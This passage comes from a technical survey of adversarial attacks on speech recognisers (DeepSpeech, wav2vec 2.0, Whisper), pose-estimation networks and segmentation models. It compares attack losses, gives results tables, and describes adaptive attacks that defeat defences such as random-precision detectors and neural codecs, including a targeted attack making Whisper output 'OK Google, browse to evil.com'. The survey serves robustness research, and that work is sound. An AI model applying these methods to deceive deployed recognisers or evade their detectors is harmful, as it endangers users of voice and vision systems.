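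They tested the attack on the first 100 clips in the test set of Mozilla Common Voice, a collection of volunteers' recordings, targeting ten randomly chosen wrong phrases for each clip. All 1,000 attacks succeeded, with a mean distortion of −31 dB, so the perturbation's peak was about 2.8% of the recording's. They compare this to the difference in loudness between the background noise in a quiet room and a person talking. The 95% interval ran from −45 dB to −15 dB, and at −15 dB the perturbation's peak is almost 18% of the recording's.

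### A fixed alignment and a margin for each frame

The CTC loss spends some of the budget on characters that are already right. If the target is "ABCD" and the recogniser outputs "ABCX", only the last letter has to change, but the CTC loss also rewards making the "A" more certain. Carlini and Wagner's second stage replaces it with a margin in each frame, which they print as

$$\ell(y, t) = \max\big(y_t - \max_{t' \ne t} y_{t'},\, 0\big)$$

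Here $y_t$ is the score of the desired symbol. The sign appears to be reversed. If the desired symbol has a score of 0.2 and another has 0.7, the printed loss is already zero although the frame is wrong. If the scores are the other way round, the loss is 0.5 and minimising it would undo a correct frame. The paper explains that the loss stops rewarding changes once the desired symbol leads, which matches

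$$\ell(y, t) = \max\big(\max_{t' \ne t} y_{t'} - y_t,\, 0\big)$$

The printed formula for hiding speech, where the target is blanks and spaces in every frame, has the same reversed sign. The experiments presumably used the correct sign, since the printed loss would have moved the search away from its target.

A margin for each frame requires a decision about which symbol belongs in which frame. Trying every alignment would take too long, so Carlini and Wagner first ran the CTC attack and took the most probable symbol in each frame of the result. They then kept this alignment fixed and minimised

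$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + \sum_i c_i\, \ell\big(f(x + \delta)^i, \pi_i\big)$$

starting from the perturbation they already had. Here $f(x + \delta)^i$ holds the scores in frame $i$ and $\pi_i$ is the desired symbol. Each frame has its own constant $c_i$ because some characters are harder to produce, and one shared constant would have to be large enough for the hardest.

*Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (2018) solves the same problem differently for an older type of recogniser, which models speech as a sequence of hidden states. It uses forced alignment, an existing algorithm for finding the timing that best fits both the recording and the desired text. If no timing fits, the attack divides the recording equally among the states.

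The second stage reduced the mean distortion from −31 to −38 dB, which more than halves its peak amplitude. Carlini and Wagner guarantee these examples only against a greedy decoder. With beam search, the output was often closer to the target than to the original phrase but didn't match the target exactly. This can happen in the three-frame example, where the blank leads in every frame. If the attacker wants silence and fixes the alignment to three blanks, the margin loss is zero and the greedy decoder outputs nothing, but beam search still outputs "a". Some of the 7 dB may therefore come from the easier decoder and the extra optimisation rather than from the margin loss.

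The distortion also depended on what the attacker asked for:

| Task | Mean distortion | Peak relative to the recording |
|---|---|---|
| Any phrase, CTC loss | −31 dB | 2.8% |
| Any phrase, fixed alignment and greedy decoding | −38 dB | 1.3% |
| 50 characters per second | −18 dB | 13% |
| Speech hidden in classical music | −20 dB | 10% |
| Silence | below −45 dB | under 0.6% |

DeepSpeech outputs one symbol per frame, so it can transcribe at most 50 characters per second. At that rate the target phrase has only one alignment, and the margin loss works without the first stage. Silence is the easiest target, which may partly explain why longer original phrases were easier to alter. With a longer recording, the attacker can silence the sounds that don't fit the target and keep the ones that do, whereas a short recording may lack sounds that the target needs.

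### Lowering one loss and raising another

Carlini and Wagner overturned Cisse and colleagues' conclusion about targeted speech attacks with the ordinary training loss, CTC, before they introduced the margin. Their search probably mattered most. It took thousands of steps directly on the waveform, and they tightened the limit only after each success. Their result shows that a targeted attack on speech doesn't need a loss built around the word error rate. It doesn't show that CTC is a better targeted loss than Houdini under equal conditions, because the two experiments used different recognisers and budgets.

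A single large step along the gradient sign could cause untargeted errors, but it was not enough to make the recogniser output a chosen target. When Carlini and Wagner compared this direction with the direction of a known adversarial example, the CTC loss at first fell faster along the gradient sign, but levelled off before the recogniser output the target. Carlini and Wagner attribute this to the nonlinearity of the preprocessing and of the many recurrent steps, and call it preliminary evidence that audio differs from images.

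Szurley and Kolter (2019), in *Perceptual Based Adversarial Audio Attacks*, repeated the targeted result on a DeepSpeech model they trained themselves. They ran PGD on the CTC loss with an $L_2$ budget and made the greedy decoder output "open the door" for all 100 recordings they sampled. One short phrase is a much easier test than 1,000 different pairs. Adding a penalty on the frequencies that listeners hear best kept the success rate at 100%. It also raised an automatic speech-quality rating from 3.3 to 4.0, on a scale that ends at 4.5, even though the perturbation had more energy.

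An untargeted attack raises the CTC loss of the correct transcript, but this gives no comparable guarantee about the number of errors. *Dimensionality-Aware Anomaly Detection in Learned Representations of Self-Supervised Speech Models* (Arcos-Holzinger, Erfani and colleagues, 2026) compares this attack with one that does not use the transcript. The tests used wav2vec 2.0 and WavLM, which first learn from unlabelled audio and then receive a CTC output layer. One version of PGD raised the CTC loss, while the other moved the values in the network's last hidden layer as far as possible from those for the clean recording. Both took 300 steps under the same $L_2$ budgets on 918 recordings. The table gives the increase in word error rate, in percentage points. The budget is given as a signal-to-noise ratio. At 20 dB, the perturbation's $L_2$ norm is a tenth of the speech's.

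| Model and loss | 10 dB | 20 dB | 30 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| WavLM, CTC loss | 46 | 20 | 8 |
| WavLM, hidden layer | 83 | 47 | 14 |
| wav2vec 2.0, CTC loss | 23 | 5 | 2 |
| wav2vec 2.0, hidden layer | 90 | 51 | 10 |

Attacking the hidden layer did more damage in every case, though the loss for that attack uses neither letters nor words. This is probably because an attack can raise the CTC loss without limit by making a few characters ever less probable, while a large shift in the hidden layer disturbs every frame. The wav2vec 2.0 figures need some caution because the paper's separate table of success rates ranks the two losses in the opposite order, as would happen if two columns had been swapped. The two tables agree for WavLM.

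### Models that generate text token by token

Whisper, an open-source recogniser from OpenAI, works without CTC. An encoder turns the recording into a sequence of vectors, and a decoder network then writes the transcript one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Each token depends on the recording and on the tokens before it:

$$-\ln P(y \mid x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{L} \ln P(y_i \mid y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}, x)$$

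This loss needs no sum over alignments, but it has a different problem. The program computes it by feeding the decoder the correct earlier tokens (teacher forcing), while in use the decoder continues from its own output. After the first wrong token, the remaining terms of the loss therefore assume earlier tokens that the decoder did not produce.

Suppose the correct transcript is "the cat sat", with one token per word. One perturbation gives the end-of-text token a probability of 0.50 at the first position and "the" a probability of 0.45, and leaves the later words certain if "the" comes first. The loss is 0.80, but a greedy decoder stops immediately and misses all three words. Another perturbation leaves the first two words certain and lowers the probability of "sat" to 0.01 in favour of another word. The loss is 4.6, but only one word is wrong. An attack that maximises the loss would favour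 the second perturbation, even though it causes fewer errors.

Some attackers deliberately try to make the model stop transcribing early. *Whisper Smarter, not Harder* (2025) describes attacks in which a short sound makes Whisper emit its end token too soon, and investigates whether suppressing only part of the transcript is harder to notice.

The gap matters less for a targeted attack that succeeds. If each token of the target is the most probable one after the target's earlier tokens, a greedy decoder outputs the target token by token, so its own text always matches the one in the loss. A total loss below $\ln 2$ ensures this, because every token then has a probability above one half. At such a loss, a beam search that ranks texts by total probability also finds the target, though one that corrects for length might rank another text higher. With CTC, a loss of 0.37 did not guarantee the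 target under greedy decoding.

The first token can still hold up the attack, as Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, discovered when the standard Carlini and Wagner attack had trouble with Whisper. They doubled the weight of that token:

$$\frac{1}{L + 1}\Big[2\,\ell_1 + \sum_{i=2}^{L} \ell_i\Big]$$

where $\ell_i$ is the cross-entropy of the $i$-th target token. Later tokens are probably easier because the decoder also predicts text from text. After "OK Google, browse to", the rest of a web address needs less support from the sound.

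With this change, Olivier and Raj made Whisper transcribe between 53% and 100% of recordings as "OK Google, browse to evil.com", depending on the version. The test used only 17 recordings, so 53% is nine of them. English-only versions were easier to attack than multilingual ones, and the largest multilingual version required the loudest perturbations, averaging 26.6 dB below the speech.

An untargeted attack, using 200 steps of PGD on 75 recordings, raised the word error rate of Whisper's largest version from 1.6% to 34.1% at a signal-to-noise ratio of 40 dB. White noise as loud as the speech, with a hundred times the amplitude of the attack's perturbation, raised it to 32.6%. Whisper's large training set made it much more resistant to ordinary noise than a smaller Transformer recogniser (one built from attention layers), but models of similar size were about equally vulnerable to the untargeted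 attack.

Multilingual Whisper also has a step that works like an image classifier: it chooses one language from a fixed list before it transcribes. Olivier and Raj attacked this step with 30 iterations of targeted PGD at 45 dB, and didn't need to target the transcript. When the medium-sized version mistook Armenian or Lithuanian for another language, its word error rate exceeded 100%, which is possible because the transcript can contain more wrong words than the reference has words.

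### White-box results on current speech models

Recent untargeted attacks mostly use the training loss that belongs to each model. Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026), in *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, attacked the base versions of Whisper and wav2vec 2.0 on 1,000 recordings from LibriSpeech. They scaled each recording to a peak of 1 and ran 100 steps of PGD under several $L_\infty$ budgets, with teacher-forced cross-entropy for Whisper and the CTC loss for wav2vec 2.0. The table gives word error rates in percent:

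| Budget | None | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper, random noise | 5.3 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 5.6 | 6.1 |
| Whisper, PGD | 5.3 | 38.5 | 76.8 | 82.1 | 95.5 |
| wav2vec 2.0, random noise | 3.9 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 5.2 |
| wav2vec 2.0, PGD | 3.9 | 10.1 | 17.4 | 23.2 | 34.1 |

The large robustness advantage that the table shows for wav2vec 2.0 may be partly due to the loss, which also differs in the comparison. Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues' results suggest that CTC is a weak choice of loss for an untargeted attack on this model. *TransferBreaker* (Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason for doubt. It used a stronger version of PGD on two Whisper models and two large CTC models, with recordings in Polish, Portuguese and Arabic. Word error rates rose from 13–38% to 102–171%, and the CTC models collapsed along with Whisper.

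Nafez and colleagues limited each sample's change to 4.5% of the recording's average (root-mean-square) level. If that level is a tenth of the peak, as is plausible for speech, the limit is 0.0045 of the peak, close to the budget at which Prescott and colleagues measured 17.4%. The gap between the two results shows that an attack on the CTC loss can severely damage recognition, and that one moderate PGD result shouldn't be taken as the worst an attack can do to the model. It doesn't isolate the effect of the optimiser, because the languages, recordings and model sizes also differ.

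*Beyond Waveform Robustness* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also found that the strength of the search mattered, in tests on the small version of Whisper. Ordinary PGD raised the word error rate on LibriSpeech from 4.8% to 61.1%, and a variant that accumulates momentum from earlier gradients raised it to 77.7%. An attack that makes Whisper stop early reached 99.5%, close to the 100% that an empty transcript would score. The budgets aren't identical, because the early-stopping attack puts a short universal sound before the speech instead of altering every sample, and Liao and colleagues tuned each method separately under minimum standards for audio quality.

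These results also weaken an old objection to untargeted attacks, which is that they often cause only spelling errors. Carlini and Wagner held this view, and *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019), which attacked an earlier encoder-decoder model called Lingvo, repeated it. In the white-box tests of Nafez and colleagues, the character error rate was between 55% and 89%, far higher than misspellings alone would produce.

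*Hearing the Unspoken* (2026) tested four attacks that created perturbations using CTC models, without access to Whisper. Whisper's word error rate stayed within about 1.5 percentage points of its clean value of roughly 4%. The white-box results show that this reflects a mismatch between the models, not a general resistance to small perturbations.

Targeted attacks now work on all the main speech recognition designs. In *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)*, Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026) trained each design in three number formats, then ran a Carlini and Wagner attack for 4,000 steps on 100 LibriSpeech recordings, each with its own target phrase. The attack reached at least 99% of the targets on eleven of the twelve English models and 92% on the other, a 16-bit version of Whisper.

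### Defences and attacks that take them into account

Pizarro and colleagues noticed that many of these examples fail when the same model runs with a different numerical precision. Their defence picks one of three formats at random for each recording: 32-bit numbers or one of two kinds of 16-bit numbers. This hardly affects clean speech. For the models trained with 32-bit numbers, the results were:

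| Model | Targets reached, original precision | Targets reached, random precision |
|---|---|---|
| CTC | 100% | 61% |
| Recurrent encoder-decoder | 100% | 59% |
| Transformer | 100% | 69% |
| Whisper | 100% | 56% |

More than half of the attacks still succeed, partly because the defence picks the original format a third of the time. The same idea can serve as a detector that transcribes a recording in all three formats and raises an alarm if the transcripts differ too much. It measures the difference by word error rate, so an attacker can't follow its gradient. Pizarro and colleagues got around this by minimising the ordinary loss for the target, averaged over the three formats. If all three versions are transcribed as the target, the transcripts agree and the detector raises no alarm.

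On CTC models for German, this adaptive attack reached every target with perturbations hardly louder than before, and the detector did no better than chance. When the precision test was combined with a measure of the model's uncertainty, the attack still succeeded but became much noisier. In the most extreme case, the average signal-to-noise ratio, measured over short segments, fell to −0.5 dB, so the perturbation was slightly stronger than the speech. Pizarro and colleagues report these adaptive results only for the German CTC models, so it is unknown how much noise an attack would need to evade the combined defence on Whisper.

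Other defences change the audio before recognition. Olivier and Raj added random noise to the input of the base version of Whisper, which lowered its word error rate under a 35 dB attack from 90.3% to 35.6% but raised it on clean speech from 3.4% to 9.6%. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems*, Żelasko, Joshi and colleagues (2021) passed recordings through a vocoder, a network that regenerates the waveform. Even when they attacked the vocoder and the recogniser together, the output remained far from the target phrase.

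Prescott and colleagues tested neural audio codecs, which compress sound by replacing each vector in a learned representation with the nearest entry in a stored list. Further lists then approximate the difference that remains. At a perturbation budget of 0.001, compressing the adversarial recordings with these codecs lowered Whisper's word error rate from 38.5% to between 8.9% and 11.1%, while MP3 compression lowered it to 19.6%. A moderate number of lists worked best because too few damaged the speech and too many preserved the perturbation.

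In that test the attacker ignored the codec. Choosing the nearest entry is piecewise constant, so the codec puts the same kind of zero gradient in front of the network that a decoder puts behind it. Prescott and colleagues first treated the codec's gradient as that of the identity function, as Carlini and Wagner had done for MP3. This produced a weak attack and made the defence look better than it was. They then replaced the choice of one entry with a weighted average of all entries $e_j$, where $r$ is the vector to encode:

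$$w_j = \frac{\exp(-\|r - e_j\|^2 / \tau)}{\sum_k \exp(-\|r - e_k\|^2 / \tau)}$$

A large $\tau$ spreads the weights over many entries, and a small one concentrates them on the nearest. The attack gradually lowered $\tau$ from 1.0 to 0.1. In the final test, which used the real codec, the advantage of a moderate number of lists largely disappeared. Prescott and colleagues did not tune this schedule for each codec, so a better attack may exist.

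Recent results on adversarial training, in which the model learns from perturbed recordings, mainly cover transferred attacks. Nafez and colleagues fine-tuned public models for particular languages and attacked them with examples made on the original public versions. The average word error rate under attack was 92.6% after ordinary fine-tuning, 42.8% after standard adversarial training and 27.8% with their own method, which trains partly on perturbations computed from the public model. When the attacker made the examples on a substitute model trained with the same defence, the rate was between 37% and 49% on the three models tested in Polish and Portuguese. An attacker with the defended model's weights could presumably do at least as much damage.

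## Human pose estimation, where a heatmap stands between loss and joint

Each output of a pose model belongs to a known joint, such as the left wrist, so the model has no alignment to infer. Most pose models output a heatmap for each joint. The difficulty for an attacker is that the training loss compares whole heatmaps, even though the predicted position depends mainly on the highest cell.

### Coordinates and heatmaps

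DeepPose, an early pose network, is a direct regression model. It converts the image into a list of features, and its last layers turn these into two coordinates for each joint. A natural loss is the squared distance from the true positions:

$$L_{\text{coord}} = \sum_i \|\hat p_i - p_i\|^2$$

The gradient flows unbroken from this distance through the coordinates to the pixels. The loss also tracks PCKh closely for a single joint, which counts as wrong once its distance passes the threshold, but less closely for a whole body. On the MPII benchmark, which marks 16 joints, one joint that is 200 pixels off adds as much to the loss (40,000) as all 16 joints being 50 pixels off. If the head measures 40 pixels, PCKh counts one error in the first case and 16 in the second.

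A heatmap model learns from a target map $t_i$ for each joint, usually a Gaussian bump that equals 1 at the true position and fades around it. The loss is the squared error over all cells $c$:

$$L_{\text{heat}} = \sum_i \sum_c \big(h_i(c) - t_i(c)\big)^2$$

Nibali, He and colleagues explain the appeal of heatmaps in *Numerical Coordinate Regression with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018). A convolutional network applies the same weights everywhere, so it can find a joint in a part of the image where the training data rarely placed one. But the final layers of a coordinate regression model learn little about such positions.

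### When a larger error leaves the joint in place

Take a heatmap with three cells and a joint in the middle one, so that the target is (0, 1, 0):

| Predicted map | Squared error | Highest cell |
|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8, 0.6) | 0.36 + 0.04 + 0.36 = 0.76 | Middle, correct |
| (0.1, 0.5, 0.55) | 0.01 + 0.25 + 0.30 = 0.56 | Right, wrong |

An attacker who maximises the squared error will choose the first map, even though it leaves the predicted joint where it was. Nibali and colleagues point out the same problem in training, where a step that reduces the squared error can make the predicted position less accurate.

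A squared error below 0.5 guarantees that the peak is correct, because the smallest error that makes another cell as high as the middle one is 0.25 + 0.25, reached when both are 0.5. But no error, however large, guarantees a wrong peak. For example, the map (9, 10, 9) has an error of 243 and still puts the joint in the middle. Squared error is therefore better suited to a targeted attacker, who minimises it against the map of a chosen position, than to an untargeted one.

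A real heatmap has thousands of background cells, which makes the problem worse. Suppose a 64 by 64 map matches its target perfectly and the bump has a standard deviation of one cell. Moving the bump to the far side of the map produces an error of about 6.3. Adding 0.05 to every cell produces a larger error, about 10.2, without moving the predicted joint.

Networks may not produce such a haze in practice. Shah and colleagues found that heatmaps under attack still resembled the ideal bumps used in training. In targeted attacks, the map often had two bumps, one at the true joint and one at the target. Their numerical comparison can't rule out a uniform haze, because it treats the values as unnormalised log-probabilities, so raising every cell by the same amount doesn't affect the result. But the maps they show have ordinary bumps, so squared error is probably a better guide than the arithmetic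 suggests.

The attacker can avoid this problem by using a margin for each joint, which is the highest heatmap value outside the PCKh threshold minus the highest value inside it. If both outer cells in the example lie outside the threshold, the margin is −0.2 for the first map and 0.05 for the second, which ranks them correctly. Cisse and colleagues chose wrong positions in this way for their Houdini attack. *Local imperceptible adversarial attacks against human pose estimation networks* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) argues that attacks based on decision boundaries cannot be used on pose models. That seems too strong for a model that takes the peak of a heatmap, since picking one cell out of 4,096 is a classification.

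Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness for Pose Estimation via Stable Heatmap Regression*, give two reasons why a heatmap's peak can move easily. A difficult image may produce several peaks of similar height, and the Gaussian target makes the highest cell only slightly higher than its neighbours. The rival peaks matter far more for an attack on PCKh, because a move to a neighbouring cell shifts the joint by only about four image pixels, while the threshold for a 40-pixel head is 20 pixels.

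### Averaging positions instead of taking the peak

Soft-argmax is a weighted average of all positions, like the one Sun and colleagues used in training. It first turns the heatmap into weights that sum to 1, and a constant $\beta$ controls how strongly they favour the highest cells:

$$w(c) = \frac{e^{\beta h(c)}}{\sum_{c'} e^{\beta h(c')}}, \qquad \tilde p = \sum_c w(c)\, c, \qquad \frac{\partial \tilde p}{\partial h(c)} = \beta\, w(c)\,(c - \tilde p)$$

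The derivative shows that raising a cell's value pulls the average towards that cell, more strongly if the cell is far from the average or already has a large weight. An attacker can therefore maximise the distance between $\tilde p$ and the true joint by backpropagating the gradient of that distance to the pixels.

In models that decode their heatmaps this way, the decoder is no longer an obstacle to gradient attacks. Nibali and colleagues found that one network trained with their version of the decoder was 2.0% more accurate than with heatmap matching at a resolution of 56 by 56 cells, and 90.5% more accurate at 7 by 7. Much of the benefit in training therefore comes from avoiding the limited precision of a coarse grid.

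If the model locates a joint by taking the heatmap's peak, soft-argmax is only a surrogate for that step, and the two can give different positions. Suppose cell 10 in a row has a weight of 0.6 and cell 60 has a weight of 0.4. The peak is at cell 10, but soft-argmax returns the weighted average, which is cell 30, where the heatmap has no weight. If the joint is actually at cell 10, soft-argmax is off by 20 cells even though the model's own decoder is correct.

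*2D/3D Pose Estimation and Action Recognition using Multitask Deep Learning* (2018) notes that the average is close to the peak only if the map is sufficiently pointed. If the three cells of the map (0.1, 0.5, 0.55) are numbered 1 to 3, the peak is at 3. The average is 2.14 with $\beta = 1$ and 2.73 with $\beta = 20$. With $\beta = 500$ it is practically 3, but its derivative with respect to the highest cell is only about 0.000000007. Increasing $\beta$ therefore brings the average closer to the real decoder's output, but eventually shrinks the gradient towards zero, which is the real decoder's gradient.

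*3D Human Pose Estimation with 2D Marginal Heatmaps* (2018) also points out that, with soft-argmax, the spread of the heatmap has no effect on the loss as long as the average stays the same. If an attacker flattens a peak evenly on all sides, the next step becomes easier, but the loss stays the same.

Few studies compare attack losses for pose estimation. Liu and colleagues tested three on HigherHRNet, a model for images with several people, while changing about 4% of the pixels. Average precision fell from 67.1% to 60.5% with a loss on the difference between heatmaps, to 63.2% with what they call a joints squared-error loss, and to 62.3% with a version of that loss that focuses on difficult joints. They conclude that perturbing heatmaps works better, but they give no formula for the other two losses. The heatmap loss also changed the images slightly more, which may explain some of its advantage.

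### One step, ten steps and a hundred

Shah and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of gradient attacks on pose models, testing DeepPose and five heatmap models on MPII and COCO. The heatmap models were two stacked hourglasses, one with two stages and one with eight; an hourglass with an attention mechanism; Chained Predictions, which predicts the joints one after another; and DLCM, which also learns how joints combine into larger body parts. They attacked each network through its own training loss, using either one large gradient-sign step or many small ones.

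The models differ in accuracy before any attack, so the study reports relative PCKh, the score under attack as a percentage of the original score. A model that falls from 88 to 22 has a relative PCKh of 25. With a budget of 8 brightness levels, the most resistant model gave these results on MPII:

| Sign-gradient steps | Relative PCKh |
|---|---|
| 1 | About 75 |
| 10 | About 20 |
| 100 | Under 5 |

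(The paper names two different models as the most resistant, the two-stage hourglass attacked through all its outputs and DLCM, which kept 21.6 after ten steps.)

Shah and colleagues conclude that pose models are relatively robust, because attacking them takes more than the ten or so steps that usually suffice against classifiers and segmentation models at this budget. They suggest that this is because PCKh is a lenient measure and because the models repeatedly shrink and enlarge their internal maps. But harmful perturbations still exist within the budget, and the attack only needs more steps to find them.

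The squared error may also help make a single step weak. On a clean image the heatmap almost matches its target, so the gradient depends on small leftover errors. If the target value at the true cell is 1 and the network outputs 0.95, the first step lowers the output, but if the network outputs 1.05, the first step raises it and strengthens the correct peak. Coordinate regression doesn't have this problem, because increasing the squared distance pushes a joint further in the direction it is already slightly off.

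Attacks also shift the predicted positions of some joints more easily than others. Averaged over the models, untargeted attacks left necks with 35% of their original score and heads with 24%, but knees with 6% and hips with 3%. Shah and colleagues suspect that heads are harder to attack because they appear in similar places across the training crops. The training loss doesn't account for this difference, and it keeps increasing as an attack further changes the predictions for hips that are already wrong.

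They also asked 36 people to compare original and perturbed images. From the ratings, they estimated that a viewer would notice the change in 48% of cases at a budget of 8, 17% at 4 and about 1% at 2. The perturbations used for the table above are therefore often visible, although few viewers would find them annoying.

### Robust heatmaps or a poorly matched loss?

Heatmap models resisted attacks better than direct regression. To make the comparison fair, Shah and colleagues gave both designs a ResNet backbone. After ten attack steps at a budget of 8, the heatmap model kept a relative PCKh of 17.3, against 6.8 for DeepPose, the regression model. Only DeepPose was pretrained on ImageNet, but that doesn't explain the gap, because pretraining made the heatmap version more resistant in their tests.

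They also advise researchers to move away from regression in three-dimensional pose estimation. A ten-step attack on a network's depth-regression component raised the average joint error from 60 to 360, roughly the level of an untrained network.

Their own explanation for the gap weakens the case for calling it robustness. They say the regression loss translates directly into PCKh after thresholding, whereas the heatmap loss correlates less strongly with PCKh. If so, the heatmap model scores better partly because the attacker is maximising a less useful quantity. The gap was even wider with a single-step attack, which fits the problem of leftover errors. In the Houdini experiments, a different loss did far more damage to an hourglass network than squared error did in the same number of steps.

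The ranking of models by robustness can also change with the loss. An hourglass network outputs heatmaps after every stage, and the attacker can include all of them in the loss instead of only the last. In targeted attacks, this raised the share of joints that reached the target from 66.3% to 80.5% for a two-stage network and from 60.5% to 73.0% for an eight-stage one. With this loss, the two-stage network became easier to attack than DeepPose.

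Some of the advantage may still be real. A targeted attack lowers the squared error between the predicted heatmap and a chosen one, and a low enough error guarantees that the predicted joint lands where the attacker chose. When the attacker used only the usual outputs, DLCM was again the most resistant model and DeepPose among the least. The figures of 17.3 and 6.8 combine the effects of the network and the loss, so a fairer test would attack both designs with a loss based on the PCKh threshold and continue until neither score fell further.

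### Choosing a target pose

Targeted attacks on classifiers often aim for the least likely class. A pose model has no equivalent, because choosing the lowest-scoring cell in each heatmap separately would rarely give joint positions that form a body.

Shah and colleagues draw the target at random from the real poses in the validation set, accepting only those with a PCKh of zero against the pose in the image. Every joint then has to move by more than the threshold, and the target is still a pose a person can adopt. They measure success as PCKh against the target, so an attack that moves twelve of sixteen joints to within the threshold of their target positions scores 75%.

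Targeted attacks needed more careful tuning than untargeted ones. The best step size was about a third as large, and a single step didn't work. After 100 steps at a perturbation budget of 8, about 90% of joints reached their targets. With the tuned attack, hips reached their targets most often (82% on average), while wrists and heads did so only about half the time.

### Finding people before finding joints

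Systems that detect people first and then estimate a pose in each crop are called top-down. Because the crop interrupts the gradient, Shah and colleagues attacked only the detector of theirs. Their bottom-up system, HigherHRNet, finds all joints at once and then groups them into people. There they could attack both the heatmaps and the numbers that the model uses for grouping. The table gives average precision as a percentage of its original value after ten steps, on 1,000 COCO images:

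| Budget | Top-down, detector only | Bottom-up, heatmaps and grouping |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5 | 7.8 |
| 4 | 14.8 | 1.2 |
| 8 | 7.0 | 0.7 |

The attack targeted only half of the top-down system, so this doesn't show that bottom-up systems are weaker. The two models did fail differently. At a budget of 8, the number of people predicted per image rose from 2 to 119 for the bottom-up model and from about 7 to 12 for the top-down model.

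Mroczek and Kepski (2026), in *A Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Human Pose Estimation and Keypoint-Based Action Recognition*, measured how much of the damage from their attack came through the detector that supplies boxes to the pose network. The attack lowered the average keypoint similarity of a ResNet-50 system by 0.132, but by only 0.054 when the pose network received boxes from the clean frames. For a system based on MobileNetV2, a smaller network, the drops were 0.149 and 0.085. The detector thus accounted for roughly half of the damage, so an attack that ignores either the detector or the pose network misses much of the potential effect.

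An attack can also target the pose network alone. Liu and colleagues perturbed only the cropped person areas for ViTPose, a top-down transformer model, and ten steps of PGD lowered its average precision from 69.3% to 44.5%. On HigherHRNet, however, their PGD attack left 69% of the original precision at a budget of 16/255, whereas Shah and colleagues left less than 1% at half that budget. The settings probably explain part of this difference. Liu and colleagues list a step size of 16/200, which is larger than their budget, so a single step can take a pixel to its limit and the search can hardly make fine adjustments. Their HigherHRNet result is therefore weak evidence about how robust the model is.

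### Recent attacks and benchmarks

Research on pose attacks from 2025 and 2026 is sparse. Mroczek and Kepski write that the robustness of pose estimation has received comparatively little attention and that most work on it concerns still images. They cite only two other pose attacks from 2026, a white-box attack that uses keypoint similarity and a method for improving transfer between models. *LatentStealth* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2025) attacks a related task, estimating a person's pose and body shape to generate digital humans. It creates the perturbation in a learned representation of the image, rather than directly in the pixels, to make it harder to see.

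The attack by Mroczek and Kepski needs no surrogate because it uses no gradient. It starts from a video frame with strong noise, tries 30 random changes of equal size, and keeps the one that makes the predicted pose least similar to the pose in the clean frame. It repeats this for 15 rounds, using up to 902 model runs per frame, and reuses the perturbation in the next frame. Keypoint similarity suits this search better than PCKh because it changes even when a joint moves too little to cross a threshold.

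The damage was modest. Keypoint similarity on the ResNet-50 system fell from 0.736 to 0.605, while random noise with the same number of queries lowered it to 0.692. A program that recognises actions from the predicted poses lost 6 to 14 percentage points of accuracy across four pose models.

The established robustness benchmarks for pose estimation use corrupted images. In *When Human Pose Estimation Meets Robustness*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2021) built COCO-C, MPII-C and OCHuman-C by applying 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, noise and snow, at five levels of severity. These corruptions aren't designed to fool a particular model, so a good score doesn't show that the model would withstand a gradient attack.

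Luo and Liu (2026), in *From Decoupled to Coupled*, try to prove that an attack is impossible. Their method computes a set that contains every heatmap the network could produce for a given range of images. An integer-programming solver then searches the set for a heatmap whose peaks, taken together across all keypoints, are in unacceptable positions. The solver handles the peaks exactly, so the method needs neither soft-argmax nor squared error. Finding no such heatmap proves that the model is robust on that range, but finding one is inconclusive, because the set also contains heatmaps that the network cannot produce. The range consists of mixtures of one image and a few perturbed versions of it, which is far narrower than a budget that lets every pixel change independently. Such a proof therefore wouldn't rule out the attacks of Shah and colleagues.

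## Semantic segmentation, where one perturbation must change many pixels

Of the three tasks, segmentation is the closest to image classification. Each pixel is a small classification problem of its own, so the attacker has no alignment to guess and no heatmap to turn into a position. The usual attack loss is the training loss, the average cross-entropy over all $N$ pixels:

$$L_{\text{CE}}(x) = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

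Here $p_i$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct class at pixel $i$. The loss is differentiable with respect to the image, so PGD can maximise it without modification. In *SegPGD*, Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) ran 100 steps of PGD with a budget of 8/255 against an undefended PSPNet, a standard segmentation network. Its mIoU fell from 76.6% to 3.4% on Pascal VOC and from 74.0% to 0.3% on Cityscapes.

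Against networks trained to resist attacks, plain cross-entropy can leave many more pixels correct than other losses do with the same perturbation budget and number of steps, because it directs much of the attack at pixels that are already wrong.

### Wrong pixels dominate the gradient

As in classification, the derivative of cross-entropy with respect to each logit is the probability of that class, minus 1 for the correct class. Take a pixel whose correct class $y$ has probability $p$ among $K$ classes. The squared length of its gradient $g$ is $(1-p)^2$ plus the squares of all the wrong classes' probabilities. *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* derives the bounds

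$$\frac{K}{K-1}(1-p)^2 \;\le\; \|g\|_2^2 \;\le\; (1-p)^2 + (1-p)$$

The lower bound is exact when the wrong classes share the remaining probability equally. The upper bound holds because the square of a probability never exceeds the probability. Both bounds rise as $p$ falls, so the pixels misclassified with the highest confidence have the largest gradients.

With the 21 classes of Pascal VOC, the gradient has a length between 0.01 and 0.10 for a correct pixel at $p = 0.99$, and between 1.01 and 1.40 for a flipped pixel at $p = 0.01$. These bounds imply that the flipped pixel's gradient is at least ten times as long. The real ratio is much larger because the upper bound is loose for confident pixels. If the wrong classes divide the remaining probability in the same proportions at both pixels, the length is proportional to $1-p$ and the ratio is 0.99/0.01, or 99. The divisions that minimise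 the ratio still give about 72.

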